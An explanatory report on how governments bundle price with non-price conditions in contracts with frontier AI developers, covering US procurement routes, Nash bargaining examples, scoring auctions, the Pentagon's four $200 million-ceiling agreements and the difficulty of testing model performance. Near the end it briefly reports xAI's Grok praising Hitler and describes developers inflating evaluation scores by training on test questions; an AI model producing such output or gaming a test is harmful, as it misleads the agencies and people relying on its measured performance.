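# Bundling price with non-price conditions in government contracts with AI developers

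## What is a government buying, and what counts as a non-price condition?

A government that wants the most capable general-purpose AI models usually gets them from frontier AI developers, the companies that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agreement between the two sides sets a price. It also settles how well the system must work, what officials may do with it, who may inspect it and how either party can leave. Bundling means negotiating these matters together, so that a government can pay more in return for inspection rights, say, or accept limits on use in return for a lower price. (American procurement officials also use the word for merging several smaller requirements into one large contract that small firms struggle to win, which is a separate subject.)

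### What developers sell

The simplest product is a seat, a licence for one employee to use a chat service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a month or a year. An agency that builds a model into its own software usually pays by the token instead. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and the developer counts both the tokens that go into the model and those that come out. The agency's bill therefore rises with use, which makes it harder to predict than a bill for seats.

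When an agency wants a model that fits its own tasks, the developer may train an existing model further on the agency's documents or build a version for a single mission. Ownership matters more for these models, because whoever holds the rights decides who may change them later. Roland Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), argues that the US Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War) needs contractors to license it the rights to modify and upgrade military AI, with or without their help.

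Developers also supply engineers, who work beside officials, connect the model to government databases and fix what breaks. For secret work, the engineers need security clearances and the model must run on a classified network, which is closed to the public internet. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, Anthropic was the first frontier developer on such networks, and military users there reached its model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform owned by the software company Palantir. When a developer supplies its model through another company's platform, its commercial agreement with that company may govern how the military uses the model, regardless of what the developer has agreed directly with the Pentagon.

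### Price terms and non-price conditions

Price terms set how much the government pays, what unit it pays for, when it pays, and how long the rate holds. Every other right or duty in the agreement is a non-price condition. A package is one agreement in which the parties negotiate price terms and non-price conditions together and can trade one for the other. The table gives an invented example of each kind of term.

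| Kind of term | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Amount, timing, unit and duration of the rate | The agency pays a fixed yearly fee per seat, and the rate holds for two years |
| Performance | How well the system must work | The service runs for at least 99.9% of each month |
| Access | Which models, versions, data and staff each side can reach | The agency gets each new model on the day of its commercial release |
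| Use | What officials may and may not do with the model | Officials may not use the model to track named individuals |
| Data and oversight | What the developer may do with government data, and what the government may inspect | The developer may not train models on the agency's documents |
| Public interest | Duties that serve people outside the agreement | The developer gives a share of its subcontracts to small firms |
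| Enforcement and exit | What follows a breach, and how each side can leave | Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice |

Some terms fit more than one category. A payment that falls due only when a model passes a test is both a price term and a performance term. In federal rules, "non-price factors" are the qualities officials compare when they choose between bids, such as technical merit and past performance. An agency can give those factors great weight and still sign a contract with no unusual conditions.

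Many of the conditions in the "use" row come from the developer's acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with its model. These policies typically prohibit using the model to help with weapons or covert surveillance. The developer writes the policy for its customers in general and can usually revise it. A government that signs the standard contract accepts the policy. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has instead sought a term that permits "any lawful use".

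### How the purchasing route sets the default

An agency's purchasing route limits what it can bundle with price even before bargaining starts. Each route has default terms that apply unless both sides agree to change them, and some routes allow far more change than others. Tillipman's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, March 2026) describes the five most common American routes and matches the official texts on most points.

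Four of the five fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. The Trump administration has been rewriting the FAR since 2025. Agencies adopt the new text part by part as a deviation from the old rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking comes later.

**Commercial purchase under FAR Part 12** is the most common route for AI, and it treats a model as ordinary commercial software. The developer's terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the default. Wilson Sonsini's *The FAR Part 12 Rewrite* (2025) dates the new version to 14 August 2025. Under this *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies must buy commercial products where these meet their needs, and must take commercial software under the licences that the public gets, so far as those licences fit federal law and the agency's needs. Officials generally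 may not require a supplier to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. They also may not require wider rights to use or modify the software, except by mutual agreement. Tillipman notes that a supplier often wants something extra in return for wider rights. An agency that pays for those rights is already bundling price with a non-price condition.

A contribution to the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that Part 12 treats the government as just another large customer, which leaves it poorly placed to compel disclosure of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or audit logs. The wording of the rule supports a slightly milder conclusion, that officials cannot routinely insist on such disclosure but a developer is free to agree to it.

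In addition to the commercial terms, a contract includes standard clauses required by whichever statutes and executive orders apply, on matters from whistleblower rights to human trafficking. A developer cannot bargain these away. Officials can add further clauses only through a formal deviation or a rule in their agency's own supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for civilian government, has proposed an AI clause for its supplement.

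Part 12 also favours fixed prices and forbids cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the government pays whatever the work turns out to cost. An agency that wants to pay a developer to run open-ended safety tests would therefore have to agree a price beforehand, pay by the hour up to a ceiling where the rules allow it, or buy the tests outside Part 12.

**Add-ons to existing licences.** An agency that already uses Microsoft or Google software can get AI with hardly any separate purchase, because Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini arrive as upgrades covered by the older agreement. To change one AI term, the agency would have to reopen the entire software deal, so the standard commercial terms typically stay in place. Local governments have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes American cities whose employees obtain most AI tools outside formal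 solicitation, where there may be nobody in a position to ask for special terms.

The General Services Administration's (GSA) Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue from which agencies order "at pre-negotiated prices" (Washington Technology, *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule*, 2025). GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it on 5 August 2025. Agencies benefit because ordering is faster. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that without the schedule, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms.

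The default terms are whatever GSA and the developer put into the master agreement. An agency that orders later has limited authority to modify that agreement, and it generally cannot override the developer's acceptable use policy if the agreement contains one. The new Part 12 makes the master agreement more important because it directs buyers to existing government-wide contracts first. Most of the bargaining therefore happens once, at GSA, and a condition that GSA leaves out is hard for a single department to add.

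**Negotiated procurement (FAR Part 15)** gives officials the most freedom within the FAR to write their own terms on use, data, transparency and oversight. The starting point is the agency's request for proposals, which lists the terms it expects. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 15 provides for "back-and-forth negotiation" and for several ways of choosing a winner. In the tradeoff approach, officials may take a more expensive offer if its benefits merit the extra cost. In the lowest-price approach, they set minimum requirements and must take the cheapest offer that meets them. An agency that uses this approach largely gives up the chance to pay for conditions stronger than the minimum.

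The freedom comes with a lot of procedure. *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15*, an official guide for contracting officers, lays out the steps of a competitive negotiation. The officer picks the proposals best suited to further talks, negotiates with every responsible bidder in that group, and tells each one about the deficiencies and significant weaknesses in its offer. All bidders still in the running then get equal time to submit a revision. According to Tillipman, agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI because it is slow. Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, presents Part 15 as an option when other methods and existing contracts don't meet the need, or when a purchase calls for proposals and negotiation.

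Commercial and negotiated purchases can overlap. For commercial purchases above $9 million, officials normally combine Part 12 with the procedures of Part 15, and Part 12 prevails where the two conflict. A large AI contract can therefore involve negotiation and still start from the developer's public licence.

**Other transaction agreements** fall outside the FAR. The Government Contractor, a trade journal, reported in 2020 that the Pentagon calls most of their terms "fully negotiable". Neither side's standard terms apply by default, so a developer can negotiate for restrictions and the government can negotiate for broad rights. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) lets officials invite companies to propose their own terms, and notes that the government has more room to negotiate intellectual property than in traditional contracts. Payment is also flexible, and Defense Acquisition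 University's *Other Transactions* lists fixed prices, payment based on spending, payment at milestones, and mixtures of these.

The guide describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set price and performance terms together in 1994, when it asked for a high-altitude drone in a two-page description. The aircraft, later called Global Hawk, was to reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours and cost no more than $10 million. The price limit was firm, but companies could trade most aspects of performance against one another.

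This form has become central to military AI. A Pentagon memorandum of 6 March 2025 made other transactions the default form of award under the department's software acquisition pathway, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, and the Pentagon used them later that year for agreements with four frontier developers. The law still sets limits. Rules on public spending and on the integrity of procurement apply, and a prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions, which Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions* sets out:

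- a company new to full defence cost-accounting rules, or a nonprofit research institution, takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or such newcomers;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior official finds that the circumstances justify an arrangement that an ordinary contract could not provide.

A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without further competition, if companies competed for the prototype and the original agreement provided for production. The conditions in a small pilot may then become the starting point for a much larger purchase. The parties also have to write their own versions of terms the FAR would otherwise supply, including a way to settle disputes. The university warns that the lack of standard processes can cause problems for inexperienced teams.

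### Agreements that are not ordinary purchases

Governments in many countries also sign memoranda of understanding with developers. These are written statements of what the two sides intend to do together, such as trying out AI in public services or sharing research on risks. They usually involve no payment and create no duty that a court would enforce. They can cover almost any non-price subject in the table, but without a payment, the government can't offer money for a firmer promise or withhold it if the developer loses interest. The promises become easier to enforce if the parties later copy them into a paid contract.

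In conditional public support, a government gives a developer a grant or time on a publicly owned supercomputer, and the developer accepts duties in return, such as publishing its results or opening the finished model to public researchers. The support goes to the developer's own project, and the government may receive no service. A developer that breaks the conditions can lose the rest of the support, or have to repay what it has received if the agreement provides for that.

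Some American research agreements work similarly. When the Pentagon funds research through an "other transaction" agreement, by law it should contribute no more than the other parties do, as far as practicable. It describes an even split as the general default, and treats the company's share as a sign of the company's commitment to develop or sell the technology later.

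## Why put price and conditions in the same agreement?

Some conditions are worth more to a government than they cost a developer to grant. Both sides gain if the government pays the developer to grant such a condition, but they can make that trade only while the price and the condition are both still negotiable. Economic theory predicts that two well-informed parties who are free to set any price will agree on the conditions that create the most combined value, even if one party is much stronger than the other. Several of the assumptions behind that prediction do not hold for government contracts with AI developers.

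### The basic bargain

The surplus from an agreement is its value to the buyer minus the seller's cost of carrying it out. A party's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, and the party has no reason to sign for less.

An invented negotiation shows how price and conditions fit together, with all figures in millions of dollars. A developer's service is worth 100 to a government and costs the developer 40 to supply. The government would also like the right to have its inspectors examine the developer's logs and safety tests. This audit right is worth 30 to the government and costs the developer 10, mostly in staff time. The two sides are also discussing a right to use the model without restriction. The government values that right at 15 because it expects to need it rarely. The developer puts the cost at 40 because it expects some staff and customers to leave. If the talks fail,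 the government can buy a weaker model, which would be worth 35 to it after subtracting the price. The developer has no other use for the capacity, so its outside option is worth 0.

The service alone produces a surplus of 60. The audit right raises it to 80. Adding unrestricted use would then cut it to 55, because the developer would lose 40 and the government would gain only 15.

The standard account of how two parties divide such a gain comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. The mathematician John Nash measured each party's gain from the point where the two do not cooperate at all. He then required three things of a solution:

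- no other available outcome would make both parties better off;
- parties in symmetrical positions gain equally;
- taking away options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.

Nash proved that only one outcome meets these requirements, the one with the largest product of the two gains. With the audit right and a price of *p*, the government gains 130 − *p* − 35, or 95 − *p*, over its outside option, and the developer gains *p* − 50. The product (95 − *p*)(*p* − 50) is largest halfway between 50 and 95, at a price of 72.5, where each side gains 22.5. Nash noted that the gains are always equal when the parties can pay each other in money and an extra dollar matters about as much to each of them across the range of prices.

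The table applies the same calculation to all four possible packages.

| Package | Value to government | Cost to developer | Surplus | Price | Government keeps | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | 100 | 40 | 60 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| Service and audit right | 130 | 50 | 80 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| Service and unrestricted use | 115 | 80 | 35 | 80 | 35 | 0 |
| Service and both rights | 145 | 90 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 10 |

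Both sides do best if the agreement includes the audit right but not unrestricted use. The audit right raises the price by 20, so the government pays 20 for something it values at 30, and the developer receives 20 for something that costs it 10. If the parties then added unrestricted use, the price would rise to 100 and each side would be 12.5 worse off.

If the weaker model goes off the market and the government's outside option falls to 0, the gain from the best package rises from 45 to 80. Each side takes 40, and the price rises to 90. The agreement still includes the audit right and excludes unrestricted use. The outside option lowers the gain from all four packages by the same amount, so it affects the price but not which package is best.

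Differences in bargaining skill work the same way. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, the parties split the gain equally because whoever has the larger share would lose more if talks broke down, so they have less reason to be tough. The model also allows for one side to be the stronger bargainer. If the developer were strong enough to take two thirds of the gain of 45, the price would be 80, and the deal would still include the audit right.

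On this account, a government in a weak position should expect to pay more for its conditions rather than have to give them up. If it does lose valuable conditions, one of the account's assumptions has probably failed.

### When the price cannot move

Nash also worked out an example in which the parties have no money. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and under Nash's rule Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, but Bill gives it up because he has no cash to make up Jack's share. If the values were in dollars and Bill could pay Jack, he would keep the ball, and their total gain would rise from 17 to 18.

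Contract terms can take the place of money in the same way. Developers have offered their services to US agencies almost free through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals. At a price of zero, the developer in the example loses 40 on the service, so it signs only if it expects enough future business from the deal. If it expects future business worth 45, it will supply the service but refuse the audit right, because the two together cost it 50. The government would pay the other 5, but the price is fixed at zero.

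A developer that expects future business worth 100, however, could grant both rights at a total cost of 90 and still profit. A government that can insist on its terms would then ask for both, since neither raises the price it pays, even though the unrestricted-use right reduces total surplus by 25. A fixed price can therefore lead to too few conditions or too many, depending on what the developer expects to earn later.

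Threats can also push a bad term into an agreement. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to bargaining with threats. Suppose the government can impose a loss of 50 on a developer that refuses its terms, for instance by shutting it out of other contracts, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in 2026. The government holds the price at 72.5 and demands unrestricted use in addition to the audit right. This raises the developer's costs to 90, so it loses 17.5 by signing, but it signs because refusing would cost it 50. The government is 15 better off than before, and the developer is 40 worse off.

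The threat can make the developer accept an extra term only if that term costs it no more than 72.5, which is the 22.5 it makes from the package without unrestricted use plus the 50 it would lose by refusing. (The price is also 72.5, but this is a coincidence.) A developer that put the cost of unrestricted use at 80 would refuse and take the punishment.

A government in this position could do better by using its threat to lower the price. If the government loses nothing by carrying out the threat and the price is negotiable, the equal split gives a price of 47.5 for the service and the audit right. The government then keeps 82.5, compared with 72.5 when it forces unrestricted use into the deal at the old price. Coercion alone therefore doesn't explain why a government would insist on an inefficient term. The price must also be hard to lower, or the officials must care more about the term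 than about the money. The second is quite plausible where savings go back to the treasury and the officials get no credit.

### Private information and competition

Nash assumed that each party knows exactly what the other wants. In practice, only the developer knows what an audit would cost it, and it has reason to exaggerate. Suppose the right to audit is worth 30 to the government and would cost the developer 10. If the developer claims a cost of 35 and the government believes it, the government drops a right that would have added 20 to the surplus. If the government instead disbelieves all such claims and offers a flat 20 for the right, a developer whose true cost is 25 will refuse, even though the right is worth more to the government than it would cost the developer.

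The legal scholars Albert Choi and George Triantis argued in *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design* (2012) that bargaining power can affect non-price terms, not only price as the simple theory holds. Private information helps explain how. An audit is riskier for a developer if inspectors are likely to find something embarrassing, so the government can learn something about a developer's systems from its willingness to accept one. A government with little leverage may avoid asking for an audit, for fear of appearing distrustful or slowing the deal. A stronger government can ask every developer for one and learn from their answers. Refusal is weak evidence, though, because a well-run company may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

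Competition gives officials another way to find out what conditions cost. In a scoring auction, as Asker and Cantillon (2010) define it, the buyer announces how it will rank offers, suppliers bid on every dimension of the product, and the highest score wins. The government in the example could award 100 points for the service, 30 for an audit right and 15 for unrestricted use, and subtract one point for each million in price. Suppose one developer offers the service alone for 60 million, a second offers it with an audit right for 75 million, and a third offers it with both rights for 120 million. They score 40, 55 and 25, so the second wins. Each developer has reason to include the audit right if it can supply it for less than 30 million, and to leave out unrestricted use if that would cost it more than 15 million, so the officials get the right package without having to know any developer's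 costs.

The government can do slightly better, however, than announcing points that match its true values. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, found that a buyer gains by giving quality somewhat less credit than it thinks quality deserves. When the buyer demands high quality, a supplier with unusually low costs has a larger cost advantage over its rivals, which it can keep as profit. By giving up a little quality, the buyer shrinks that advantage and pays less. The government might therefore offer 25 points for an audit right that it values at 30. This works only if officials can commit to the announced rule, because once the bids are in, they will be tempted to pick the offer they prefer. If they can't commit, the auction yields more quality than the buyer would choose, given what it has to pay for it.

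*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) compares scoring with other ways of buying products that differ in quality. In its model, scoring is better for the buyer than a price-only auction with a minimum quality, a format that closely resembles the lowest-price approach in American negotiated procurement. Scoring is also better than "menu auctions", in which each supplier offers several combinations of price and features, and "beauty contests", in which the buyer does not announce how it will weigh the offers.

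These results depend on real competition among suppliers, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Their costs also tend to move together, because they buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of engineers. *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997) analyzes a case with correlated costs, in which the buyer can't get the best outcome from a single round of bids and has to choose a supplier first, then bargain with it over quality. That second step is the two-party negotiation Nash described, so outside options still matter after the auction.

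### Conditions that are hard to measure or verify

The form of payment can change how well a developer carries out its other duties, so it is often unrealistic to treat the value of each right as independent of how the government pays, as the example does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker or supplier who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The buyer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for measured results. The joint surplus is the buyer's benefit, minus the supplier's cost of effort and a charge for the risk the supplier bears because the bonus is uncertain. The fixed amount only divides this surplus between the two sides, much as the price does in Nash's model, but the bonus affects the size of the surplus by changing what the supplier works on.

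Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. A developer paid according to its score on a published AI benchmark would face a similar temptation.

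Suppose an agency pays a developer for each benefit claim its model processes. The agency can count claims every day, but it may not discover wrong decisions until people appeal months later. The payment encourages the developer to favor speed over accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one task becomes less attractive as the competing tasks become harder to measure. In some cases the best contract pays a flat fee, even though the buyer can measure part of the work well.

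An agency that gives up bonuses can instead restrict the developer's other work. For example, it could pay a flat fee and require the developer to reserve certain engineers for its project. An agency could also separate the tasks, paying the developer a bonus for speed and a different company a fixed fee to check accuracy. Both the restriction and the separation are non-price conditions, and the agency can't choose them sensibly before it knows how it will pay. The two sides therefore have a reason to negotiate price and conditions together even when neither wants to trade one for the other.

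Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who found that concern for quality helps explain why governments use cost-plus contracts. Because these contracts reimburse the supplier's costs, the supplier has less to gain from lowering quality to save money. The commercial purchasing procedures that most American agencies use for AI forbid cost-reimbursement contracts, so those agencies have to protect quality mainly through the other terms.

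Some duties are too vague to write down, or too hard to prove in court. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* to decide when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. In their model, the two sides can see the quality of a service but cannot prove it to an outsider, so no enforceable contract can specify it fully. The outcome therefore depends on who has "residual control rights", the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A private contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without approval, but to be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally.

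A hosted AI service fits this model fairly well, because the developer controls the AI system and the servers. Suppose a developer could save 8 by sending some of an agency's requests to a smaller AI system. The change takes 3 of engineering effort and lowers the service's value to the agency by 6 because accuracy falls, so together the two sides lose 1. The developer makes the change anyway, because it keeps the saving of 8 while the agency bears the loss of accuracy. Now suppose the developer could build an improvement worth 10 to the agency for an effort of 6. It expects to get only half of that value when it negotiates payment, so it doesn't build the improvement, and the two sides miss a gain of 4. Raising the contract price would change neither decision.

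If the agency had a right to approve changes, the developer would need its consent to use the smaller model. The developer would not pursue that change, because half of the net benefit of 2 would not repay its effort of 3. But the same right would also discourage some harmless savings. If a change saved 8, took 5 in effort and had no effect on accuracy, the developer would expect to keep only 4 of the saving and would not make it. Hart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about government employees, who have weaker incentives both to cut costs and to improve quality because they need approval for either. They apply the argument mainly to private prisons, as a way to organise that debate rather than settle it. Whether an approval right in an AI contract is worth the savings it discourages depends on how much damage unseen cost-cutting could do.

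Some conditions also depend on others for verification. A promise not to train on government data may be worth little unless the government has the right to audit compliance. The example leaves this out because it just adds its figures together. Officials who price each condition separately will tend to undervalue an audit right, because part of its value is making the rest of the agreement enforceable.

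### Precedent, the public and later changes

A developer's cost of granting a condition includes the effect on its other customers. The audit right costs 10 in the example, but if five other governments then demanded the same right without paying for it, the total cost would be 60, and the developer would refuse to sell it for 30. This does not contradict Nash's result, because the two parties would still choose the package with the largest joint surplus. Keeping the terms confidential can reduce the cost to the developer, but it also makes it harder for the public to see what its government has agreed to.

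The surplus also leaves out effects on anyone outside the agreement. If unrestricted use harmed people whom neither side took into account, the figures would overstate the value of that term. Hart and colleagues first assume that the official who signs perfectly represents society, and only later allow for corruption and patronage. An official who wants a quick announcement, or a future job with the developer, may agree to terms that do the public little good.

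The government may also pay more if it leaves the audit right until later. In the simple theory, it could buy the service for 52.5 and add the audit right later for 20, paying the same 72.5 in total. But once its staff rely on the system, switching to the weaker model may no longer be practical. If the government waits for renewal to ask for the audit right and its outside option has fallen to 0, the service and the right together cost 90. Agreeing on both at the start, with a price that holds through the renewal, would save it 17.5.

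Settling everything at the start is also risky, because models and their uses change quickly and some terms will soon be out of date. In *Designing Contract Modification*, Choi and Triantis (2026) consider how parties can leave room for changes without exposing each other to pressure. They suggest setting the damages for breach below the full loss, so that a party stuck with a bad term can credibly threaten to break the contract and the other side has a reason to renegotiate. A duty to act in good faith when changing terms keeps a party from using that threat just to extract more money. Choi and Triantis argue that this explains why many long-term commercial contracts combine such damages with a good-faith duty. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, raises the question of whether courts should uphold changes that only move money from one party to the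 other. The same question will arise in some government contracts for AI, since either side may gain leverage after signing.

### The case against packages

A single price doesn't show what each condition costs. A legislator who sees a contract for 72.5 can't tell that 20 of that pays for the audit right, and so can't judge whether the right is worth the money. If the next administration drops the right, it may not know to ask for a lower price. The developer can also describe an expensive package as the cost of safety when most of the increase is profit.

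Officials can ask for separate quotations, with and without each condition. In the example, they would see prices of 52.5 and 72.5, a difference of 20. Asking for separate quotations becomes unmanageable as the number of conditions grows. Two optional conditions make four possible packages, and ten make 1,024. A developer without competitors can also overcharge for the conditions it dislikes. Separate quotations are therefore most useful for the few conditions that cost the most, and when at least two developers are bidding.

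Packages can also fail completely over one term. Suppose the developer in the example puts the cost of unrestricted use at 65 instead of 40, and the government will not sign without that right. The package with both rights is now worth 145 and costs 115. The surplus of 30 is less than the 35 the government can get elsewhere, so the talks collapse. An agreement on the service and the audit right alone would have made each side 22.5 better off.

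The government and the developer could instead sign an agreement on the terms they already accept and negotiate over unrestricted use separately. That protects the gain from those terms and suits a government that needs the service soon. But a party that cares most about the disputed term may refuse to split the package, because the risk of losing the whole deal pressures the other side to give way.

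## How can payment be tied to performance, and what does a nearly free offer change?

A developer that has already received full payment has little financial reason to fix a disappointing model. An agency can create that incentive by making part of the payment depend on how the model performs after the contract is signed. The usual designs differ in what triggers a payment and in who bears the loss when the model falls short.

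### Payment designs

A hypothetical agency wants a model to summarise medical records for the staff who decide disability claims. It could set a fixed price for each milestone: $1 million when the developer has connected the model to the agency's files, $2 million when the summaries pass a test on old claims, and $1 million when 500 staff are using the tool. The developer then carries the risk that the work costs more than it expected, but the agency could still pay for poorly chosen milestones. For example, the developer would earn the last $1 million once 500 staff log in, even if they find the summaries useless.

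The agency could choose metered use instead. At 50,000 tokens per claim, 40,000 claims a month use 2 billion tokens, which cost $8,000 at an assumed rate of $4 per million. An agency that dislikes the tool can use it less, but it pays for bad summaries as well as good ones. If a new version of the model uses three times as many tokens to reach the same summary, the monthly bill rises to $24,000 for the same number of claims.

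A holdback is a share of each payment that the agency keeps until it confirms that the work performs as required. Keeping 10% of the milestone payments for 90 days would let the agency withhold $400,000. That may not be enough to make the developer fix a serious fault. If the repair would cost $600,000, the developer would lose less by forfeiting the holdback, unless it also fears a lawsuit or a bad reference.

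Service credits are refunds for poor service after launch. Say the developer charges $100,000 a month for hosting and promises that the service will run 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. One month it fails for seven working hours, and the agency gets back 10% of the fee, or $10,000, under the contract. If 300 claims staff sat idle at $50 an hour, the agency lost $105,000. The credit covers less than a tenth of that loss and gives the developer only a weak reason to prevent the next failure.

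An evaluation gate splits the project into stages, and the agency commits money to the next stage only if the model passes a test. Suppose the first stage costs $2 million, the second costs $10 million, and the finished tool has a 40% chance of working. The tool is worth $30 million to the agency if it works and nothing if it doesn't. An agency that commits to both stages at once pays $12 million for an expected value of $12 million, so it expects to gain nothing. With a gate and an accurate test, it pays for the second stage only when the tool works, and its expected gain is 0.4 × (30 − 10) − 2, or $6 million. If a quarter of the tools that don't work pass the test anyway, the agency wastes $10 million on 15% of its projects, and the expected gain falls to $4.5 million.

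The largest reward may come after the last gate, in the production contract that can follow a successful prototype under an other transaction agreement. The prospect of that contract can motivate a developer far more than the payment for the pilot, but the contract is not guaranteed, so a cautious developer will discount it heavily. An agency that awards the production contract without a second competition gives up the rival bids it could have used to judge what production should cost.

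### The Pentagon's four agreements: a $200 million ceiling and $2 million of money

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most an agreement can pay out unless the parties amend it, while an obligation is money the government has legally committed. The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists three of the agreements with a "value" of $200,000,000 each and an obligation of $1,999,998 each, about 1% of the ceiling.

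HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a public spending record named for the agreement's number, gives the same figure for Anthropic and rounds it to $2.0 million. HigherGov's records for Google and AIQ Phase LLC match it to the dollar, so the figure isn't a sign that Anthropic got less than its rivals. (AIQ Phase must be the company that signed for xAI, since the other three signed under their own names.) OpenAI's record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, lists an amount that differs by one dollar and a start date one month earlier.

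| Developer | Start | Ceiling | Obligated | Date of record | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Anthropic | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase) | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 | 14 July 2027 |

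The four ceilings total $800 million, and the obligations total about $8 million. The official notice gives July 2026 as the estimated completion date for the work. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, which fits the end dates in the table.

Three of the records are too old to rule out later payments. OpenAI's record is more informative because it dates from a month after the company signed an amendment covering classified networks. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and raised the obligation by one dollar. Spending records can lag behind events, and the Pentagon may pay for some of the work through other agreements. US Cyber Command, for example, signed its own agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on AI platforms. HigherGov lists $3.5 million for that agreement, all of it obligated, which is more than the Pentagon had committed under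 the agreement with a headline value of $200 million.

The notice describes the agreements as "fixed amount", so a developer's spending should not change its payment. In September 2026, a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which made it clearer what the developers had to deliver. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the developers agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to share information with the Pentagon, teach seminars, take part in tabletop exercises (simulated crises talked through by participants) and forecast the risks of coming models. Later versions added deliverables that the government blacked out. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026 provided for company engineers to work alongside military units.

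The Intercept's account gives no payment schedule and no price for any single deliverable. Many of the items it describes are activities, such as a briefing or an exercise, which a developer can complete whether or not its models turn out to be useful. The stronger incentive is probably the other 99% of the ceiling, which the Pentagon can release gradually, much as the invented agency does with its gate, or not release at all.

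Federal AI contracts now commonly have ceilings far above the amounts agencies have obligated. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected contracts whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. In their 2022 analysis, agencies had obligated $261 million of a potential $355 million, or 74%. The share was 15% in the 2024 analysis and 8% in the newest set, which runs from September 2023 to March 2026 and covers $7.2 billion in obligations out of a possible $91.8 billion. Some of the drop reflects how new the contracts are. Denford and colleagues also found that contracts priced order by order account for most of the potential value, which they interpret as a wish to stay flexible while agencies experiment. A legislator or investor who treats a ceiling as revenue will therefore greatly overestimate the business.

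### Why a model's performance is hard to write into a contract

Tying payment to performance requires a test, and the result applies only to the version tested. In July 2025, the month of the Pentagon's announcement, xAI's model Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, traced the episode to an updated system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A developer can change those instructions in minutes without changing the model. An agency can require a new test after each change, but it first has to learn of the change, and someone has to pay for the test.

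Luck also matters more than buyers tend to assume. Suppose the gate in the disability example requires 95% of summaries to be accurate, and the model's true rate is 93%. On a test of 200 claims, the model would pass by chance about one time in six. If the developer may submit three versions of this quality, each tested on 200 fresh claims, there is about a 42% chance that at least one passes. With 2,000 claims, a single version would pass less than one time in a thousand. But an expert who needs 15 minutes to check each summary would spend 500 hours on that test, and the agency would need fresh claims for the next version.

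Developers can also improve a score without improving the service. A developer that knows the test questions can train on them, and it can run the test with expensive settings that it later turns down. Public benchmarks are the most vulnerable to this, and they also measure the wrong thing for most agencies, since a model that solves hard mathematics problems may still miss a contradiction between two doctors' letters. An agency can get a better test from its own past cases, kept secret from the developer, although assembling them takes staff who know the work.

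Developers' published results from government work tend to measure speed. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months, and that 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains. Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. These are large gains if the output is sound, but OpenAI gives no error rates for either case. A contract that paid for speed alone would repeat the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which the supplier neglects whatever the buyer does not measure.

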